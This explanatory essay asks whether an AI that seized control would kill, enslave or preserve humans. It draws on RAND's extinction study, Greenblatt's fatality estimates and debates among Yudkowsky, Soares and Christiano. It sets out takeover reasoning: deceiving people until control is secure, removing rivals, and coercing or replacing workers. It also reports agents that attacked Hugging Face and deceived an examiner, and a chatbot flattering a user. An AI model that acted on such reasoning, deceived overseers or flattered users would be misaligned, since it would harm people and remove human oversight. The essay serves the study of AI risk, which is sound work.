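An AI wouldn't need to hate people to harm them. Carlsmith noted that harming people could be useful to a system if they were threatening its objectives or competing with it for resources. This reason to kill is strongest during a struggle for control, while people can still switch off machines or launch missiles. It is much weaker once the AI has won, since people who have permanently lost power are not much of a threat. It might still apply to survivors who could rebuild an industrial society or create a competing AI, but a few thousand herders would be far from able to do either.

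An AI could destroy the human habitat as a by-product of industrial growth. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing land for farms, without hostility toward the animals. An AI that kept building factories, power stations and data centres could do the same to people through the land it used and the heat it gave off.

An AI with the goal of killing everyone would have a reason to look for the last survivors, but it is hard to explain how an AI would come to have that goal. Axios divided experts' worries into people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it, and someone deliberately giving an AI this goal would be an extreme case of the first. Training could also produce the goal by accident, but a misaligned system could have countless other goals, and it isn't clear why it would have this one.

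Of the three, extinction as a by-product needs the fewest assumptions about the AI's goals. The AI only has to have a goal that takes a lot of energy or material, and care too little about people to leave them what they need. But a great deal has to happen in the physical world, and industrial growth has to continue on Earth until nowhere is habitable.

### Whether AI could reach everyone

A team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the second stage in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely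 spread. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate to kill everyone. They did not consider whether an AI would try to do so.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

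The team found diseases harder to dismiss. Even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually restore the species. They believed AI might kill an even larger share, but isolated communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would then have to find and kill them. The team could neither show that disease was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out.

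Deliberate climate change, or malicious geoengineering, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Extra carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, RAND's researchers called this "a true extinction threat" but said it was unclear what AI would contribute to it.

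Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. They considered the last especially important because even a successful attack would leave survivors, and the AI would have to go on acting after the people who maintained its power supply were dead. But they recognised that a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

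They concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, and that extinction was implausible unless someone or something intended it. But Vermeer thought people could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He wrote that it was not absurd to say AI could kill everyone, though Scientific American ran his article under a subtitle emphasising how difficult that would be.

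### Why remote survivors might die anyway

RAND's scenarios mostly start with humans in control and an AI trying to kill them. The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the AI would take control first. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory, but show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. The group's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of a country of nine million. Once an AI had control, the group argued, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan" if that were its goal.

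A commenter objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction and not loss of control. The commenter was right about RAND's scope, but the order of events still matters, because an AI that already ruled the world would not need to hide a weapons programme from inspectors and could take as long as it liked. The Dutch example supports only the first stage, loss of control. Most people in the Netherlands survived the occupation, and an argument for extinction has to explain why people under AI rule would not.

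*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, accepted that an AI might not bother to hunt people in remote places who posed no threat. But those people would still be exposed to the effects of everything else it did. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and people can develop immunity to a disease, while an industrial civilisation can keep growing until it runs out of matter and energy. If, for illustration, an AI's industry doubled in size every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty. It might kill the survivors without targeting them, by covering the land with power plants, heating the surface with waste energy or capturing the sunlight that crops need.

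RAND's finding about the climate lends this some support. The route that RAND considered a true extinction threat would make the whole planet uninhabitable, so people in remote places would die along with everyone else. RAND thought geoengineering on that scale had to be intentional because someone would need to hide it from human observers. After a takeover, observers might see what was happening and be unable to stop it. In that case, the AI would not need to intend extinction, as long as it had some other reason to heat the planet or use up its surface.

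The table applies RAND's four requirements to each reason for killing people. The entries are inferences from the arguments above, not RAND's own findings.

| | Removing rivals | By-product of growth | Goal of killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at human extinction | No, only at removing threats | No | Yes |
| Controls physical systems | Yes | Yes, on an enormous scale | Yes |
| Deceives or persuades people | Until it has secure control | Until it has secure control | Until it has secure control |
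| Runs without human help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kills remote survivors | Only if they seem dangerous | Yes, if growth goes far enough | Yes, if it can reach them |

The by-product argument has its own weak points. It assumes that one AI, or a cooperating group of them, has uncontested control, that its goals call for growth with no early limit, and that expanding somewhere other than Earth wouldn't be easier. AISafety.info acknowledged that people might survive if the AI cared about them even slightly, perhaps because of a deal, and an AI could have other reasons to spare some of them. If growth were slow, people might live under AI rule for generations before the growth killed them.

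### The slow path

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control without the power-seeking AI systems that Carlsmith's argument requires, and without a sudden leap in what AI can do. People would hand over one task after another because AI did it better or more cheaply. It might be sensible for a company to replace its staff with AI, or for a government to let AI draft its policies. But people influence companies and governments partly because those institutions need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Each replacement would reduce that need, until people were only nominally in charge of institutions that no longer responded to them.

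This slow path to disempowerment doesn't depend on Carlsmith's premise four. He left such cases out of his estimate because they don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, so anyone who finds the slow path plausible would need to add to his 5%.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a sudden event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it might once have withstood brings it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the same division for dangers that arise from AI's place in society. Its accumulative risks, none of which requires any single system to behave badly, include mass unemployment, concentration of power, and people's growing inability to tell truth from fiction or to manage without AI.

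It is less clear how the slow path would kill everyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes AI displacing people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive. That could cause terrible poverty and many deaths, but it is a weak argument for extinction, because some people own land or shares and others could grow food. Grey and Segerie give mass unemployment as an example of a catastrophic risk, the kind from which humanity can generally recover. To kill everyone, an economy run by AI would probably have to keep growing until it destroyed the human habitat, as it would after a sudden takeover. People would have longer to notice and object, though their objections might have less effect each year.

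The timing is also a problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like those of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption for an accumulative catastrophe, because a society too fragile to withstand a shock may also be too fragile to keep its chip factories running, and AI progress could stall before humans had lost control for good.

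One contributor to the work on gradual disempowerment is much less doubtful. In a statement that appeared in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, this researcher expected AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless something changed. The researcher thought humanity could then be completely disempowered and go extinct, quickly or gradually, and that this might be more likely than not. This is a personal judgement about both paths together, with no separate probability for gradual extinction.

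### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect AI to change society gradually, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they counted as normal technologies even though both transformed the world. They objected to utopian and dystopian predictions because both treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They used "normal technology" as a description of AI now, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

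If they are right, the first stage of the argument fails at several points. Organisations that adopt AI slowly can test it on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a dangerous system is less likely to look safe (premise three). Failures would emerge as they do with faulty products, leaving time for lawsuits and regulation before the damage ran into trillions (premise four). No single system would be far enough ahead of the rest of society to disempower it (premise five). This objection is stronger than the complaint that AI takeover sounds like science fiction, because it explains why each step would be difficult.

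They therefore advise governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient. According to a summary by the blogger oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. The blogger agreed that they were probably closer to right than wrong about how much the labour market would change by 2035. But the LessWrong version of the essay called it a non sequitur to conclude that a technology is normal because its early effects are gradual. Effects can build up slowly at first and still lead somewhere that no earlier technology could have led.

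That reply shows that disaster is possible even if adoption is slow, but not that it is likely. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more specific challenge, because the process it describes is companies and governments adopting AI for ordinary reasons. Electricity never took over decisions from the institutions that adopted it. Slow adoption gives people more chances to correct mistakes, but only while they still have the influence to do so and someone has a reason to use it.

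The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents complicates both sides' arguments. The agents coordinated to deceive an examiner, so the comparison with earlier technologies such as electricity is already strained. But investigators could examine what the agents had done and written, and a developer can use that evidence to change how it trains and contains the next system. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on developers doing this well enough, and early enough, each time an agent does something similar with more at stake.

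## Whether AI would keep humans for their work

An AI that ruled the world would have a reason to spare people if it needed their work. Tim Coulson, a zoologist at Oxford University, argued in The European in November 2026 that AI might enslave humanity instead of exterminating it. The Express reported on his essay. Leo Hohmann, who writes a partisan newsletter, reprinted part of that report and added his view that Hollywood plots are signals from a "Luciferian class".

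Coulson makes a more practical argument. AI still needs people to service its data centres and power supply and to build new machines, so "it would be daft to wipe us out". He fears it will slowly domesticate them instead. People would hand over dull everyday tasks, AI would start asking them to do jobs it couldn't do itself, and in time the requests would become orders. Eventually it might put people on treadmills, rowing machines and exercise bikes wired to the grid, or yoke them together like oxen. He ended by suggesting that *The Matrix* was at risk of becoming a documentary, so it is unclear how literally he meant the treadmills.

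The argument that AI would confine people for their work has three premises:

1. AI depends on human labour.
2. It will still depend on human labour after it has taken control.
3. Forcing or confining people is the cheapest way to get that labour.

Nobody seriously disputes that AI depends on people now. But to keep humans for their work, AI would have to both need their labor and be able to force them to work, and these conditions are hard to meet together. While AI depends heavily on people, they can refuse to work or cut the power, and an AI strong enough to force everyone to work may be strong enough to do the work itself.

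### People as a power source

In *The Matrix* (1999), humans have blackened the sky to cut the machines off from sunlight. The machines keep people in pods, occupy their minds with a simulated world, and draw power from the heat and electricity of their bodies.

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day gives off about 97 watts, nearly all of it as heat. This heat is hard to use because a body is only slightly warmer than the room around it. Even a perfect engine running between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C could turn only about 5.5% of the heat into electricity, or about 5 watts per person. An advanced AI chip uses around 1,000 watts, so each chip would need nearly 200 people in pods. The machines in The Matrix would also have to feed those people under a sky too dark for crops. They feed the dead to the living, but almost all the energy would be lost each time. One character mentions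 that the machines also have a form of fusion, in which case the pods would add very little to their power supply.

Coulson's exercise bikes are a better design, since muscles turn food directly into motion. A healthy labourer can keep up about 75 watts through an eight-hour shift, according to *Marks' Standard Handbook for Mechanical Engineers*. At best, cyclists turn roughly a quarter of the energy they burn into work on the pedals. A shift therefore delivers 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work and burns about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy. Staying alive for the other sixteen hours takes about 1.5 more. The pedaller eats about 3,400 kilocalories a day and returns about 15% of that energy, before any losses in the generator.

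In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI put the power capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Running it would take 12.6 million people pedalling at once, each generating 75 watts. Three shifts a day, with no days off, would require 38 million people, about the population of Poland. They would consume food energy at an average rate of roughly 6,100 megawatts, more than six times the power they produced.

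An AI capable of enslaving humanity could presumably work out that burning the food would produce more electricity than feeding it to cyclists. A power station that turned 35% of the food's heat into electricity would produce more than 2,100 megawatts. Fitter cyclists wouldn't change this, because their muscles would still waste more of the energy than the power station would.

### How long machines will need people

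People are useful to AI mainly for their manual work and technical knowledge. Technicians keep turbines running and replace failed transformers. Chip plants are even harder to run. A machine for printing the most advanced chips has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes it, relies on thousands of suppliers. Until machines can do this work, killing everyone would defeat almost any goal an AI might have.

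This dependence protects only some people directly. An AI would need power workers, miners and chip engineers, and also the people who feed, treat and train them. It would not need everyone else in the same way. It might still leave the others alone because killing them would turn the workers against it, but their safety would then depend on the workers' loyalty to them.

Nobody knows how long this period will last. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy no longer needs human suppliers by 2030. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) imagined an AI that waits 100 years. He meant to illustrate how long a machine could wait, not to forecast when robots would be ready.

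How long AI would need human workers depends heavily on how fast robots can be built. As a rough estimate, if 1% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers could keep AI's power stations, mines and chip plants running, and one robot could replace each worker, AI would need 36 million robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. At that rate, building 36 million would take 66 years, and the early ones would wear out long before the last were finished. At the rate of a million robots a month described in *AI 2027*, it would take three years.

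Making robots good enough to replace human workers may be harder than building enough of them. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a set movement in a fixed place, a much simpler task than finding and mending a broken pump in a flooded basement. In 2025, companies were trying out humanoid robots in car plants and warehouses, mostly to move parts and boxes. AI has improved much faster at writing code. Better software will probably speed up robotics too, but a model's programming skill doesn't show how well a robot can replace a turbine blade. The evidence makes it look very unlikely that robots could replace human workers within a few months, but it isn't enough to tell whether that would take three years or thirty.

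However long an AI depends on human workers, it would have an instrumental reason to end that dependence, because people who can cut off its power are a threat. It could probably get people to build their own replacements. In Stock's scenario, people and AI spend the century working together. People put AI in charge of vehicles and trade, mass-produce robots to run the factories, and train the robots to do everything people do. Then one day, when people have come to depend on the AI, it turns itself off without warning and the world goes dark. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, and he stresses how heartless and incurious an AI would have to be to want it.

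### Why an AI would bother with camps

An AI that had taken over and still needed workers could pay them, persuade them, make them dependent on it, or force them. Stock thinks it would not need force. He imagines a "middling AI" reasoning that open rule might provoke a *Terminator*-style revolt by people with nuclear weapons, so it lets humans believe they are in charge. It gets them to build power stations, make chips, carry phones everywhere and hand over control of their weapons. It also leaves them to mine rare earths, because the work is too messy for robots. Stock wrote that people are already doing this, though they would call the idea ridiculous.

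People build data centres because companies pay them, and the companies expect to make money. No AI arranged this, but it supports Stock's point about force. Millions of people already do the work an AI would need, and an AI that controlled the companies' bank accounts could go on paying them. As long as they were willing, they would not count as subjugated, although humanity might still be losing control in the gradual way that Kulveit and his colleagues described.

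Paid workers also find their own food and housing, raise the next generation of workers, and come to work on their own. The keeper of a camp has to arrange all this and provide guards as well. With one guard for every ten prisoners, a system that held 38 million people would need 3.8 million guards. The AI would have to pay or frighten human guards too, and if it had robot guards, it might be able to use them for the prisoners' work instead.

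But guarding people can be much easier than doing their repair work. An armed drone that stops people from leaving a site is far simpler than a robot that can rebuild an electrical transformer. For some years, an AI might therefore be able to coerce people almost everywhere but not replace them. Labour camps would make the most sense during that period, particularly if people had realised the AI was in charge and gone on strike.

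Even so, force works badly for skilled jobs, because a guard has to be able to tell whether the prisoner did the job properly. Prisoners at the Mittelwerk, an underground factory in Nazi Germany, sabotaged some of the V-2 rockets they were building, although the SS hanged people for it. A chip plant would be at least as easy to sabotage, since a little dust can ruin a chip. Stalin's government did get good aircraft designs out of imprisoned engineers such as Andrei Tupolev, but it rewarded them with better food and conditions than most prisoners had, and some hope of release. A superintelligence might still be much better than the SS at spotting sabotage.

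Force is more profitable when the work is simple and easy to check. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, even though employers could have paid them properly. The most common way of coercing them was to withhold their wages, which costs less than physically confining them. An AI that wanted miners could similarly subjugate people by controlling their food or money, without having to confine them.

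Coulson's version relies on dependence. His comparison with the domestication of farm animals can't be meant literally if the need for labour lasts only decades, because breeding a more obedient kind of human would take centuries. In an earlier interview, *Professor Tim Coulson on Evolution and Human Extinction*, he explained that evolution works gradually, as parents pass useful genetic changes on to their offspring. Habits change much faster, and people can become dependent on AI without any AI planning it. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) recalled an anxiety he had explored earlier in the series, that constant searching, scrolling and prompting could reshape the people who do it. He also said that visions of a superintelligent takeover distract from more immediate dangers such as deepfakes and disinformation.

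Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reversed the comparison. It argued that AI should turn out meek because humans are the breeders, and dog breeders select ruthlessly against aggression. *The Selfish Machine* similarly argued that foresighted people select for docility and obedience, but allowed that AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger. These are arguments against takeover, and they give little reassurance about what would happen if the breeding failed. Human selection also produced the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

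### Whether people could go on earning a living

Even if robots could do every job better than people, AI might still hire people because of what economists call comparative advantage. This means that a job is best done by whoever gives up least by doing it. The economics website Econlib used the example of a radiologist. If AI did the parts of the job that depend on context and judgement, it would use up computing power that could diagnose thousands of other scans. The doctor would give up much less by doing those parts.

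Suppose an AI has a machine that can either grow food or make repairs, and a person can do either job, but more slowly.

| In one hour | Meals grown | Or repairs done | Meals given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| One machine, much better at repairs | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The ordinary machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to do one repair, it could grow ten meals, while the person could grow only one. If the AI offers five meals per repair, someone who works for eight hours earns 40 meals, when she could have grown only eight. The AI gets ten repairs for 50 meals, which a machine can grow in half an hour, while doing the repairs would take it a whole hour. Both sides gain from the trade, so nobody has to be guarded to make them work.

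Now suppose the AI builds the better machine. Each repair costs it a hundredth of a meal, so it won't pay a person more than that, and she would earn at most 0.08 of a meal for eight hours of repairs. She can turn the offer down and grow her own eight meals if she has a field, but if the AI has covered the field with solar panels, she starves. This outcome is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on.

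Econlib acknowledged that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade but not how they divide the gains, and raised a concern about the wage floor if computing became cheap enough. Horses are a grim precedent. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something, but once people had tractors and lorries, a horse's work was often worth less than the cost of its feed. Unlike horses, people can own land, vote and learn new trades, but under AI rule they might only be able to learn new trades.

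In *AI Job Loss and the Limits of Comparative Advantage*, Lewis (2026) summarised an essay by the LessWrong writer claywren. Lewis wrote that the theory of comparative advantage had countered fears of automation for two centuries, but claywren thinks it will soon fail to do so. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the economics blogger Noah Smith, objected that economic models rest on simplifying assumptions that may not hold in a world full of AI.

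The theory also assumes that the two sides will either trade or leave each other alone, and does not consider robbery. This assumption matters more after a takeover than in an ordinary labour market. European colonists traded with Native Americans for centuries, and took most of their land anyway. An AI that left people alone would also have to give up land it could use, since farming takes up more than 40% of the world's habitable land. What people could demand would depend partly on how much trouble they could cause, because a purely self-interested AI would not concede more for peace than it would lose in a war. That amount would shrink as the AI's forces grew and people's weapons became less useful.

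### Ants and hens

Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, disagreed broadly with the common argument that AI wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, she argued that ants could do plenty for people, such as cleaning inside pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or mending things in places too small for a hand. People would gladly give them sugar in return, but they don't make such trades because nobody can explain the job to an ant or reach an agreement with it. AI systems can talk to people, so that obstacle would disappear.

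Grace's argument shows that a big difference in intelligence doesn't rule out trade by itself, but it assumes that the weaker side still has something to offer. Ants are useful in her examples because people don't have tiny robots that do the same jobs better. People might be less useful to an AI that could build machines of any size than talking ants would be to people.

Yudkowsky and Soares made a broader version of this objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They had often heard people argue that an AI would keep humans because humans provide something it might value. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, thought an AI that loved simplicity would love humans because they are good at simplifying things. Elon Musk's company xAI planned to make its AI care about truth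 and curiosity, on the theory that humans provide both.

To show the flaw in this reasoning, they imagined an AI that values symmetry. Humans are roughly symmetrical, and they make a lot of car wheels. But an AI could rearrange the same atoms into more symmetrical objects, or build factories that made them faster. They thought *The Matrix* made the same mistake, because there are better ways to generate heat and electricity than keeping people in pods.

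*If Anyone Builds It* then supposes that the AI does need humans. Even so, it wouldn't need the ones alive today, or need them to be free. People have no better way to make eggs than to keep hens, so factory farms keep hens in miserable conditions because that is cheap, and farmers have bred hens that lay faster. Some chickens bred for meat now grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. An AI might likewise clone or redesign humans and store them using as few resources as it could. It might later find a way to replace them, just as companies are already trying to make beef without cows. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that people would live well under an AI only if it cared about them at least a little.

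The comparison with hens is convincing for things people's bodies would produce whether or not they cooperated, but it is weaker for skilled work. Unlike a hen laying an egg, a technician repairing a transformer has to understand what the work is for, pay attention, and want the repair to succeed, or at least fear the consequences if it fails. Until robots could do the job, AI would therefore have a reason to treat technicians better than farmers treat hens.

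The disagreement with Coulson is therefore partly about timing. An AI might keep people for as long as they are the best workers it can get, even if better ones are possible, and at present people are the best available. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that can rearrange matter almost as it likes. Labour camps are most plausible between these two stages, and they could last for centuries only if the AI could rule the world but remained unable to build robots good enough to replace human workers.

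## Whether AI would keep some humans alive in reserves

An AI whose robots could do every job would have no economic reason to keep people, but it might keep some for other reasons, as people do with things they have no economic use for. In a September 2026 remark about zoos and preserves, Kokotajlo argued that AIs remaking the planet for their own purposes would destroy people's habitat, and might then keep a few people for science. IBTimes UK described the surviving humans in this scenario as a "protected curiosity".

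An AI might have reasons besides science to spare people who are no longer useful as workers. It might care about them slightly, want them as insurance in case its machines failed, or expect some other power to reward it for keeping them.

### Curiosity

Humans would be worth studying. No other known species has written books or built computers, and an AI could learn things from living people that it couldn't learn from skeletons and archives. An AI that expected to meet other civilisations might watch human civilisation for clues about how others behave.

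Yudkowsky and Soares rejected this hope in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of their book's online material. They doubted that a superintelligence would be curious in the human sense. Chess programs beat people without feeling any drive to win, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses without finding anything fascinating. An AI that did value fascinating things would be no safer for people than one that valued symmetry, because it could design more fascinating minds. And if it wanted a record of its history, it could preserve people's brains or keep a digital file of how their atoms had been arranged.

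The objection about more fascinating minds applies to an AI that wants interesting things in general, but it is weaker for one that wants to know about humans in particular, perhaps because they made it. The objection about records is harder to answer, and people treated smallpox in much the same way. After wiping it out in the wild, they kept samples of the virus for research in two high-security laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, rather than letting it survive in a reserve.

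Even an AI that wanted living human specimens wouldn't need many. RAND's researchers thought a few thousand people could restore the species, and an AI that could store genomes and raise children from them might need fewer. Once it had learned what it wanted from the people it kept, it would have less reason to keep them alive.

The environmental journalist Andrew Revkin proposed a broader version of the argument in *Good News for Earth*. He argued that AI needs energy and information, and that a living planet will always hold more information than a dead one, so AI might have reason to conserve a thriving biosphere with humans in it. He called this a hypothesis and presented it to Google's Gemini, which described it as "a compelling economic argument for human and planetary survival". That is weak evidence, since chatbots tend to praise their users' ideas. The argument also supports preserving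 other species more than it supports preserving humans. Humans have been reducing the diversity of life for thousands of years, so an AI that valued that diversity might have reason to keep far fewer of them.

### What it would cost to spare people

An AI with only a weak reason to spare people might still do so if doing so took very few resources. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius. At Earth's distance d from the Sun, that light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth catches R²/(4d²) of it. With a radius of 6,370 kilometres and a distance of 150 million kilometres, this is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would lose only that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth.

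The AI would also have to shield Earth from the collectors' waste heat or direct that heat elsewhere. The collectors would give it off as infrared, and Earth could receive about as much energy from that as it now gets from the Sun. Combined with the daylight coming through the gap, this would overheat the planet.

People need much less energy than Earth receives from the sun. At 97 watts each, 8.3 billion people use about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Crops turn perhaps 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding everyone would take roughly 1/2,000 of that sunlight. A reserve of ten thousand people would need about one megawatt of food energy, a thousandth of the power capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre.

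Some technology enthusiasts conclude that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky agreed that Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, but he didn't think an AI would leave Earth alone for that reason. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, he pointed out, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. An AI with no interest in people would likewise have no reason to give up even that small share of sunlight for them.

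Readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity and might well pay $77 to save an entire species. But humans would not be the only candidates for an AI's charity. It could use the same energy to support any of millions of other species, earlier AI models, or minds that didn't exist yet. Humans would be a less arbitrary cause than most, because they already exist and they built the AI. Yudkowsky's comparison refutes the claim that a big solar system is enough to keep people safe, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to want them alive.

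### Whether an AI would care a little

Soares had made a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in response to Grace's essay about ants. He argued that an AI completely indifferent to people could take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun. It would also have a reason to kill people, because they might build another superintelligence and killing them looked easier than policing them for ever. Horses still exist despite cars because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed humans in the same way would spare them, but Soares thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

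Christiano replied that Soares needed to talk about quantities. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's eventual resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of this gain would come from speed, since keeping Earth livable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more on protecting nature, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano argued that with so little to gain, even a faint preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh the value of their atoms. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy and thought they could easily include a slight concern for the civilisation that made it. He thought the chance that a takeover would kill billions was closer to 50% than 99%.

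He thought people were more likely to die because AIs were fighting each other. A month's delay hardly matters to an AI that rules alone, but in a war between AIs, a side that grows a few days faster might end up with most of the resources. A weak AI might also kill people during its takeover because it had no other way to be sure they wouldn't interfere.

Soares answered that his essay was only about a completely indifferent AI and he hadn't thought much about other cases. He didn't expect long wars between AIs. He gave a low probability to a future in which humanity survives but never leaves the solar system, though he wouldn't confidently rule out "a spare asteroid-turned-computer or an alien zoo". He cared little which of these happened, because humanity would lose the rest of the universe either way.

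Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought the question mattered a great deal. He wrote that most people care much more about whether someone will kill them and their families than about distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die ought to have checked that this is true. He compared such warnings to climate activists saying that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. He also disputed Soares's claim about policing, arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human and that running the guards would take few resources compared with feeding the human. If Shulman is right, the risk of a rival superintelligence would give an AI reason to guard people closely but much less reason to kill them.

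Soares's argument holds if the AI is wholly indifferent to humans, and Christiano's figures show how complete that indifference would have to be. In another exchange, Christiano pointed out that humans, the only highly intelligent species so far, devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Because AI systems learn from human writing and their developers reward them for seeming kind, he thought it would be odd to be sure that they would care a million times less than people do. Soares doubted that people are kind in the relevant sense. He suspected that, given the chance, they would reshape a weaker species to suit their own ideals instead of giving it what it wanted. But the discussion moved him somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people around and warp them.

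In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that there are many ways to care about people slightly and that few of them end well. An AI might grant every human wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offered these as illustrations and expected that an AI wouldn't care about people at all. The examples are convincing reasons to doubt that slight care would lead to a good future, but less convincing reasons to expect extinction, because some people survive in most of them.

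*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* takes the same view of conservation. People campaign for pandas, while unappealing animals such as the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice. Many people would gladly change the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living flesh. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might find some human habits just as repellent, and breed people who had no music or never felt lonely.

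### Insurance and outside buyers

An AI that ran entirely on machines could lose all of them to a single event, such as a software error it had copied to every machine or a solar storm that burned out their electronics. People would survive either one, and some might know how to restart the AI. A cautious AI might keep several separate communities so that it would not lose all its human backups to one epidemic or revolt.

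This plan is risky for the AI because people who could restart a dead superintelligence could also build a different one, or leave the old one switched off. People without those skills would be safer to keep but useless as a backup. An AI could avoid the problem by storing spare computers and robots underground or on the Moon. Keeping humans as insurance therefore seems most likely to matter in the early years, before the AI can rely on its own machines, and the need for it would end for much the same reason as the need for human labour.

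The other hope is that an AI spreading through space might meet aliens who would trade for humans, either because they valued them or because they had some use for them. Yudkowsky and Soares called this the most plausible story they knew of in which humanity survives AI. In If Anyone Builds It, the aliens buy a copy of the AI's records of Earth and use it to run digital humans in a zoo, who can debate whether everyone really died.

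Some researchers think the buyers wouldn't have to meet the AI. Christiano suggested that people elsewhere who had kept control of their own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had beaten humanity, and reward the ones that treated people kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations might spare people just in case. This is a form of acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate bargain by each acting on a prediction of what the other will do. Soares wrote that one theory of this kind had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely. Even if the theory is sound, somebody in the universe has to want humans alive and be willing to offer the AI something in return, and a buyer who only wants information would settle for the records.

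### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies, and that on average about half of the people alive at the time would die. He called the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider deaths |
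|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| An AI that wants people dead, or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5%, if growth has not already killed everyone | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

To get the overall average, Greenblatt assumed that about 35% of people would die in the 75% of cases where humanity survives. That adds roughly 25 percentage points to the 25% from extinction.

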